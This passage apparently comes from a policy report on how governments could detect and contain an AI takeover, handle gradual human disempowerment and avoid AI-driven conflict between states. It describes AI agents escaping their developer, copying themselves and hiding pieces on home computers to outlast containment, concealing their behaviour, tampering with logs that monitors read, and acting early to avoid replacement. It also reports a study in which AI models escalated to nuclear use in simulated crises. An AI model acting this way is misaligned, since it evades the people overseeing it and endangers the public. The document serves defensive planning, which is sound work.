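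Finally, governments need a way to close a body that no longer helps, because it may keep money and skilled staff from its replacement. A registry of AI chips, for example, could stop being useful if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few ordinary machines. Britain replaced its Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with one for pandemic diseases in general in 2021, after Covid-19 had shown that planning for flu was too narrow. To avoid waiting for a crisis, governments could set a closing date in the founding agreement, with a vote on renewal and a plan for moving staff and records.

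Closing dates are risky because a body built for rare emergencies looks useless in quiet years, and governments may let it lapse. A rival could also demand concessions in return for its vote to renew. Automatic renewal is therefore safer for a contact point that costs almost nothing, while an expensive inspection system should continue only if governments vote to keep it. That vote should depend on how well the body performs in varied exercises, not on how often governments have used it.

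## Whether these bodies could act in a fast takeover

A body that has prepared for the right threat may still be too slow to stop it. In a fast takeover, somebody would have to notice that a system is operating outside its limits, realise that no person is directing it, decide to contain it, and shut it out of machines in several countries at about the same time. Gruetzemacher lists five things such a system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. A government can usually cut these off only within its own territory, so a copy still running abroad could spread back as soon as the government reconnects.

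### How fast experts think it could happen

In November 2026, several forecasters sharply shortened their estimates of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4 per cent. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

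Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

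The case against a fast takeover depends on whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20 per cent chance, in the next three years, of a feedback loop that produces something like ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance of such a loop above 50 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below even (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Forecasts have also changed before. In December 2025, a new model from Lifland and Kokotajlo's group put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had (AI Futures Project, 2025, *AI Futures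 Model*).

These forecasts mostly concern when powerful AI will exist, not how long a takeover would last. In the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that year to about 18 months. But an AI system might try to seize power at any point during that period, and nobody has data on how long an attempt would take. Planners therefore have to consider warning times of hours, weeks and months.

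Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter in practice, from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. Warning time ends at the point of no return, which could come while life still looks normal.

### A time budget

The table divides the response into six stages. The middle column uses delays from real cases, and the right-hand column is a guess at what practised staff with working equipment could achieve.

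| Stage | Delay in a real case | Best plausible delay with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the developer | 54 days (Medicare breach) | 1 hour |
| Confirmation of what happened | 4 days (Medicare breach) | 6 hours |
| Domestic escalation to national leaders | 34 days (Medicare breach) | 1 hour |
| Contact with another government | 12 hours (Hainan collision) | 15 minutes |
| Joint decision | 8 days (WHO's COVID-19 declaration) | 4 hours |
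| Action to contain the system | 1 day (WannaCry) | 6 hours |
| Total | 101.5 days | 18.25 hours |
| Total after detection | 47.5 days | 17.25 hours |

The middle column is too pessimistic because the Medicare breach was long over and nobody was hurrying. It is also too optimistic, because WannaCry could not adapt when a researcher found a way to stop it, whereas a capable AI system might adapt.

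Warning time starts with the first recognised sign, so slow detection shortens the warning rather than lengthening the response. If a system needs 60 days after its escape to reach the point of no return, and its developer takes 54 days to notice the escape, governments have six days left.

With three months' warning, both the slow and the prepared response would finish in time. With three weeks, only the prepared one would, with 20 days to spare. With six hours, neither would. Preparation therefore makes the most difference when there are days or weeks of warning.

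Domestic escalation takes 34 of the 47.5 days after detection in the slow response, while confirmation and action take 12 of the 17.25 hours in the prepared one. Contact between governments takes little more than 1 per cent of the time in either case, so a faster crisis channel would save little time as long as the other government answers. A refusal like the Chinese defence ministry's in 2023 could delay the joint decision indefinitely. Reporting laws are also too slow for this kind of emergency. California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents is longer than the entire prepared response.

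### What plans and exercises have shown

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise suggests that confirmation could be the hardest stage. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former US government principals or staff and the rest were analysts. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

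The players wanted incompatible responses depending on the culprit. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for conflict around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The designers chose the week of uncertainty rather than basing it on a measured delay. If confirmation did take a week, though, the prepared response would take about seven and a half days after detection instead of 17 hours.

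Some steps, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense whoever was responsible. A government could take them while experts were still looking for the culprit, so part of the action stage would start earlier.

All four groups thought a back channel to China, set up beforehand, would help. They also doubted that the US government could shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, and one group noted that the AI agents might control the networks officials would use to coordinate. The exercise suggests that American officials would want to contact Beijing, but it had no Chinese team, so it provides no evidence about whether Beijing would respond.

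AI companies hold exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophe. Much of this planning concerns the political reaction, especially how to educate members of Congress quickly. Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

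China has a more developed written plan for AI incidents than most countries. Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. There is no public evidence that China and another country have jointly rehearsed a response to a loss of control over AI.

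In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler write that only China has a national plan for an AI crisis. The Future Society finds that the US has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Researchers have also published plans, including *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which combines emergency response with monitoring and rules on where companies may deploy AI.

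### Ways to save time, and their false alarms

Governments can decide faster if they delegate authority in advance. A duty officer might be allowed to disconnect one data centre immediately, while only a minister could cut off a region's networks and only a head of government could shut down the power supply. Gruetzemacher proposes tiered authority of this kind because the harm rises steeply with the scale of the shutdown. A widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

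An officer with 20 minutes to decide might disconnect a harmless system that hospitals rely on. Orders that lapse after a few hours unless a minister renews them would limit the damage, but they could also release a dangerous system. Gruetzemacher would therefore let operators restore service quickly after an accident, such as a runaway interaction between trading programs. But if a system is resisting control, operators should keep each measure in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

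Agreed triggers would replace some of the discussion with a rule. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could provide one. At level 4, incidents are widespread, AI systems show signs of strategic concealment, and there is measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain.

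A trigger at level 5 would probably come too late, while one at level 4 would require governments to agree on what counts as concealment. If two countries adopted the same trigger, a single mistake could shut down data centres in both, and someone who wanted to hurt a rival's AI industry could fake the signs that set it off.

Automated alerts could save more time, but rare events make them unreliable. Suppose a monitor checks the leading data centres every day, catches 99 per cent of real escapes and sounds a false alarm on 1 per cent of other days. If a real escape happens on one day in 1,000, the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

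(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the government waits until a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. Two monitors that read the same tampered logs would not be independent.

If 9 per cent of alarms are real, there are about ten false alarms for every real one. Pausing a training run for an hour ten times is tolerable if it catches an escape, but shutting down a power grid for ten false alarms would do enormous harm, and people would probably disable the switch after the first or second. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock markets or shut down nuclear reactors, mainly for accidents and limited measures.

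A false alert can also alarm another government's armed forces. Automatic messages could therefore be limited to requests that the recipient check its logs, and a person would make any request for a shutdown.

Governments can shorten the action stage by rehearsing with cloud providers. Grundy and Sadler point out that most AI developers and data centre operators do not know Australia's emergency system, and should not meet its officials for the first time during a crisis. The companies and officials could practise restricting access to a model, returning a service to an earlier version and isolating affected machines. Practice also makes a mistaken shutdown easier to carry out, so the companies should rehearse restoring service too. Publishing details of the rehearsals might help a capable AI system prepare for a shutdown.

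International organisations could act sooner by writing protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Such protocols could cover only measures that states had already authorised the organisation to take. A false alarm from an international organisation could have wider effects than a national one, since markets in many countries might react to it.

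### When there are only hours

With six hours' warning, the prepared response would come more than 11 hours too late. One government might then act alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Such a pulse would normally come from a nuclear explosion, which other nuclear powers could mistake for the start of a war. Even if a crisis channel did nothing to stop the AI, it would be valuable then because the government could use it to explain the explosion within minutes.

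Coordination bodies would have to do their containment work before a takeover began. Joint testing and incident reports might reveal dangerous behaviour sooner and give more warning. Verification might let rivals slow down without fearing that the other side was secretly racing ahead. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft.

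Verification equipment also takes time to prepare. If superintelligence arrives within a year, most of it will not be ready, and governments would have to begin with measures that need little preparation, such as interviews with laboratory staff.

First attempts at a takeover may also fail or succeed only in part, which would give governments more time. Specialists interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) do not expect loss of control to happen overnight. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that physics and computation would limit even a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when an escaped system is capable but has not yet built up backup copies. He adds that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks, so it could act before it was ready.

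After a failed attempt, governments might have weeks or months of joint work to do. Gruetzemacher imagines a contained system that has hidden pieces of itself on home computers, along with a program that reassembles them when the news shows countries reconnecting. Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 95 per cent chance of removing every copy. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

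Countries would need to compare methods, check one another's results and agree on when to reconnect. Joint testing bodies and crisis channels are much better suited to this work than to a response within six hours.

But a system capable enough to plan a takeover would have reason to wait until it could win. The failures would then come mostly from weaker systems, and the methods that stopped those might not work on a stronger one. A failure also helps only if people use the time it gives them. In *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), a METR researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident discusses it as possibly the clearest warning anyone will get. OpenAI had resumed testing after an earlier alert, only days before that intrusion.

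## Gradual loss of control without a moment of crisis

A gradual loss of control may involve no takeover to stop. Each decision to hand work to an AI system might be sensible, and none would give a duty officer a reason to call another government.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they cannot function without human work and judgement. People also steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

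Workers have received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff and human approval will lose business to one that does not. As wages shrink, companies will have less reason to make what households need.

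A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems that write and recommend content could keep such ideas alive.

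Loss of control in one area can spread to others, for instance when companies use their new wealth to lobby against regulation. A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If the state taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people will depend on a government that no longer needs them.

Gradual loss of control does not require an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone. People might even grow richer for a long time. If an economy tripled in size while workers' share of it fell from 60 to 30 per cent, total pay would still rise by half, and few voters would call that an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses could eventually outbid people for land and energy, until many could not afford basic necessities.

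### Would people really lose control?

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects that people will still own the companies and can tax whatever AI systems earn. It concludes that power would probably concentrate among owners and officials instead of everyone losing it. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, national leaders and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay's rough guess is that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

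This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is less reassuring for most citizens, who would lose influence either way. Officials who stood to gain would have little reason to look for the problem. Loyal AI advisers also might not solve every problem between countries. Two rivals might both automate their armies, against the advice of their AI diplomats, because neither could be sure that the other would stop.

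Another hope is that the law will protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) doubts that legal rights would secure lasting cooperation between people and AI systems. In its model, rights to property and contracts support trade only while an AI system gains more from trade than from breaking the rules, and its gains from trading with people vanish once it no longer depends on them. Laws would still protect people after that point if they continued to bind AI systems, so the dispute is over whether they would.

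Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out resistance, because they include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but hardly any that slows it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than those workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the EU perhaps cushioning job losses better than the United States. If he is right about resistance, strikes or violent conflict could produce moments of crisis. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

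Waiting to deal with a gradual loss of control until it appears works only if people recognise it while they still have the power to act. By then they would understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help, which is the most important objection to building coordination capacity early.

### How slow threats go unrecognised

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines creeping crises as threats to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develop over time and across places, give early signs, and receive uneven attention and an inadequate response. The danger and the attention it receives can grow at very different speeds. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985 and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis. Dutch experts had long warned about drug gangs, but politicians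 did not make them a priority until the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in 2019.

Often no institution is clearly responsible for handling slow threats. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that almost every public authority now has a crisis room and a formal method for managing risks, but creeping crises fit neither. If a bank, a court and a school each automate decisions within their own rules, each regulator may find nothing wrong, and none is responsible for assessing the combined effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no defining event.

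Officials may also fail to see a threat that nobody measures. If they do see it, they may hesitate to call it a crisis, because they would then be responsible for solving it and would be asked why they had not acted earlier. The public may prefer to live with the danger because people value its cause. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics as an example, and an AI system that shortened hospital waiting lists would have as many defenders.

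Boin and colleagues' paper is a research agenda that draws mostly on existing theories and well-known examples. Most of the examples eventually attracted wide attention, so we cannot tell from them how many slow threats fade without any response. Boin and colleagues also warn that a government can lose public trust by taking drastic measures too soon.

### What incident channels leave out

The definition Karson and Koh propose for the US-China channel excludes "slow-onset problems such as gradual performance degradation or model drift" because, they argue, these need sustained work rather than an emergency response. Both examples involve AI systems becoming less reliable, but people could also lose influence to systems that improve every year.

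The exclusion makes sense for an emergency line, because a duty officer can do nothing overnight about a half-point fall in workers' share of income. It becomes a problem if governments assume that anything the channel excludes is not worth discussing. The escalation criteria from Gomez and colleagues add related incidents together, but over at most about 90 days, and this kind of change might take a decade.

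Hotlines are therefore of little use here. Joint testing could help more, since the institutes could compare how strongly models influence people's opinions, or how often people accept bad advice from them. Kulveit and colleagues call for tests of models' emotional influence and persuasive writing, which developers measure less often than skill in mathematics or coding.

Verification could ease the competition between states. A country that kept human officials in charge of important decisions might fall behind one that did not, so it would want proof that its rivals were doing the same. The verification equipment now in development would provide little of that proof. A sensor on a chip may show that a model is running, but not whether a minister reads its advice before approving it. Inspectors would need to interview officials and enter government offices, which states would probably resist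 even more than visits to data centres.

### Regular scientific assessment

Two international bodies already review the evidence on AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report's second edition, published in February 2026, covers effects on jobs and human autonomy as well as sudden dangers. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts and which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

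The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The report's seven subjects include the economy, democracy, and culture and individual autonomy, which closely match the areas that worry Kulveit and colleagues. The panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. At the preliminary report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, according to UN News (2026).

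The panel's work has gaps when applied to gradual loss of control. CADE notes that the panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy. In a September brief, the panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition could miss a society in which every system has a working off switch but using it would be too disruptive. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who design and train it. If he is right, the panel's reports could make it even harder to work out who is responsible for a slow harm.

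The ozone treaty shows that regular assessment can help governments tighten limits when it is tied to rules. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects against ultraviolet light. The treaty requires governments to review its limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels, which now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for richer countries. They can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the vote binds every member without new ratification, but adding a chemical requires a formal amendment.

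The ozone panels had advantages that AI assessors lack. They could measure chemicals in the air, a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and industry was developing substitutes. Governments also had treaty limits they could tighten, whereas no treaty limits how much authority they may hand to AI. Ozone loss was gradual, but it still produced a striking discovery in 1985, when scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The panels' timetable is the easiest part to copy, and it would require governments to review the evidence even in years without a scandal.

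### Three indicators of human influence

An assessment body could track a few indicators and call a joint review when they fell too far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many indicators, from AI's share of the economy to the complexity of new laws. The example below uses one each for the economy, the state and culture. Its figures are invented, except for the starting share of income, which is close to the US figure.

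| Indicator | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | Review level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 58% | 56% | Below 55% |
| Planted AI errors that officials correct | 80% | 62% | 48% | Below 50% |
| Most-viewed media that people mainly made | 85% | 60% | 45% | Below 50% |

For the middle indicator, auditors would slip wrong AI recommendations into officials' work, such as advice to refuse a valid disability claim, and count how many the officials corrected. This would show whether officials still exercised judgement or just approved what the system suggested. The auditors would reverse any mistakes before they affected anyone.

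Suppose a review starts when two indicators are below their set levels. All three have fallen by 2030, but the review doesn't start until 2033. The rule could also count any indicator on course to cross its level within three years. In 2030 the score for planted errors is falling by 6 points a year and would reach 50 per cent in two years. The media indicator is falling by more than 8 points a year and would reach its level even sooner. The review would therefore start three years earlier, though there would be occasional false alarms. These would do much less harm than shutting down a data centre by mistake.

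Governments could dispute every line of the table. In a country where wages make up 50 per cent of national income and the self-employed earn another 12 per cent, workers' share is 50, 58 or 62 per cent, depending on whether statisticians count none, two-thirds or all of the self-employed income as pay for work. Only the first method would put the country below the review level. A government could also point, perhaps correctly, to rising wages. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before automation is complete.

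The planted-error test would require access to ministries, and governments would probably exclude their courts and security services. They could also train staff to spot the test. A low score might not be bad, because citizens could be better off if officials deferred to an AI system that made fewer mistakes than they did, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome.

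The media indicator would require companies to share their data and agree on how much AI assistance makes a film AI-made. A state that banned foreign AI content could score well while its citizens had very little influence. Comparing each country with its own past would avoid some arguments over whose political system is better. But a government that expected the review to recommend limits on its AI industry would still have reason to challenge the figures, especially if a rival had proposed them.

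Such disputes could damage the assessment body. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels need both independence and political legitimacy. Scientists could therefore publish the measurements and leave governments to negotiate the review levels before anyone knows which country will cross them first.

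### Could crisis bodies make a slow loss worse?

Sudden events attract attention more easily than trends because, unlike a falling indicator, they offer a clear subject and a public that wants answers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the breach at Hugging Face (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). That was a reasonable choice, and the panel had already covered slow change in its preliminary report.

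Crisis bodies might make a gradual loss of control worse by handling its symptoms well. Boin and colleagues warn that successfully treating a symptom can cause attention to fade while the underlying threat keeps growing. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops benefits for 20,000 people and an emergency team restores them within a day. Ministers could declare the problem solved, even though the agency no longer employs anyone who can assess a claim without the system.

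Preparing for a fast takeover can also give governments reasons to automate. If an attack might spread within minutes, they will want AI systems to watch networks, sort alerts and perhaps disconnect data centres. Each step could save lives but would also take a decision away from an official. Kulveit and colleagues count automating security forces among the changes that would weaken citizens' influence over the state.

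But incidents often make people notice a slow threat, as Hudson's death did. A crisis body with good records might discover that dozens of small failures over five years had happened because staff could no longer do their jobs without AI. It would need to pass those records to researchers who study trends, and governments would need to fund that research separately so that the latest emergency did not use up the money.

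## Conflict between states that rely on AI

A runaway AI system threatens every government, so each has some reason to help contain it. But in a conflict between states that rely on AI, the government a state contacts about an incident may be the attacker and may lie about what happened.

### How a conflict could start

An AI system might do something that looks like an attack by the state where it was built. A runaway agent that shuts down a power grid can at first leave much the same traces as a military cyberattack. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, warns that a state's own weapons, when on high alert, could also mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. CNAS notes that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still required a human decision,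 but some shipboard defences did not.

Automated forces could also escalate by reacting to each other. Suppose a patrol drone turns to keep a rival's drone within sensor range. The rival's software classifies the turn as preparation to fire and jams the patrol drone, and the patrol drone's fleet treats the jamming as an attack. Each step follows rules approved in peacetime, without anyone deciding to fight. Some Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021). An article on China-US Focus adds that such speed might tempt commanders to escalate.

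Rare errors matter if encounters are common. Suppose automated craft from two countries meet 10,000 times a year, and each meeting has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a mistaken shot. The chance of at least one such shot in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If a person has to approve each shot and stops nine mistakes in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Most of that benefit would disappear if the person had two seconds to decide and usually accepted the system's recommendation.

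A state might attack a rival's AI project because it fears falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an intense security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could keep the peace. A rival that built a far more powerful AI might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would not try to build such an AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

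Their escalation ladder starts with spying on developers, followed by hidden interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and then wider hostilities. They think defence is impractical, because building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

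Hendrycks and colleagues say the arrangement needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations. But the measures they recommend for keeping it stable require a good deal of coordination. Each side has to know which acts the other would punish and how. The measures also include formal understandings not to fortify data centres, inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and perhaps joint off-switches. AI inspectors might read a project's code and report only whether it complied. Most of these tools are still at the research stage.

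*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. It also points out that deterrent threats could escalate into war. If developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hidden sabotage also conflicts with making clear threats. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A government could therefore also mistake an ordinary software bug for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

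Inspections could help or hurt. Suppose a rival's dominance would cost a state 100, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, and the attack itself would cost 20, including retaliation. If p is the probability that the project would bring dominance, attacking seems worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × 100 > 20,

or when p is above 0.4. Inspectors who lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 would remove the reason to attack. Inspectors who confirmed the fear and raised it to 0.9 would strengthen it. The two governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on what follows a bad finding, such as a pause in training, so that an attack is not the only remedy.

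### Attribution and restraint

In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's design, the civilian US-China channel would not fill these gaps because it excludes attacks clearly attributed to a state, which are the incidents most likely to start a war.

After an attack by an AI model, rival states would need a way to agree on who was responsible. A panel of engineers from both countries and a few other countries could compare server logs and copies of the attacking program. The panel might establish which model acted and which machines it ran on, but it would struggle to show whether anyone had ordered the attack, so a government that had ordered it could blame a malfunction.

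Under a 1972 space law convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. A similar rule for AI agents under a state's control would not deter a government willing to pay, but it would make "it was an accident" a less useful excuse, and the victim could accept that explanation and still be compensated.

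Armed forces also need ways to show restraint that the other side can check. When the American Sixth Fleet turned towards the eastern Mediterranean in 1967, Soviet submarines could report it. The other side cannot see whether a drone's operator has switched it from automatic fire to human approval. Pulling craft back beyond the range of their weapons would be more convincing, because the other side can confirm it by radar. Military officers would have to arrange such withdrawals, since foreign ministry officials cannot order ships to turn back.

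### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed near the American carrier Essex. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and on 25 May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that their naval officers had largely negotiated.

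Captains had to stay well clear of the other side's ships and avoid hindering its formations. They could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy had to announce dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead, and report collisions through the other's naval attaché. The agreement set no minimum distances, and a committee that later considered them did not agree on any. A 1973 protocol extended protection to civilian ships.

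The navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents. The officers could discuss particular complaints in private without first settling who was to blame for the Cold War. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, though the 1985 meeting was late because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany.

American officials credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels were in the Mediterranean, and there was no serious collision. But relations were improving in 1972, so the agreement was probably not the only cause. It also could not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

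A version for automated systems could keep much of the structure.

| 1972 rule | Possible rule for automated systems | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear | Program uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a fixed minimum distance | Yes, by radar |
| Do not aim weapons or simulate attacks | Do not lock targeting radar on the other side's craft, or send AI agents into its missile-warning networks | Radar, yes; agents, only if it detects them |
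| Signal intentions | Broadcast a code that identifies the craft as uncrewed | Yes |
| Announce dangerous exercises | Announce large drone exercises | Usually |
| Report collisions | Hand over the craft's logs within a set time | Partly, since the owner could edit them |
| Review incidents yearly | Also meet after a major software change | Only if the owner discloses the change |

The new agreement would also need a rule for craft that lose contact with their operators. It might require them to withdraw along a published route and hold their fire. Software may handle fixed distances better than rules that depend on a captain's judgement, though the navies could not agree on distances in 1972. But an enemy who knew the exact distance could force drones out of an area by moving towards them, so the agreement might need to let drones hold their position.

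The 1972 agreement worked partly because sailors on both sides could die in a collision. Drones carry no crew, so states are more tempted to harass them but feel less pressure to retaliate when they lose one. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

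Rules for AI agents inside computer networks would be much harder to agree on, because governments rarely admit to operations in each other's networks and would be reluctant to discuss them at a yearly meeting. Ships meet in the open, so a first agreement could be limited to ships and aircraft.

### AI models in simulated crises

Commanders may also ask AI models for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

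| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent comply. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

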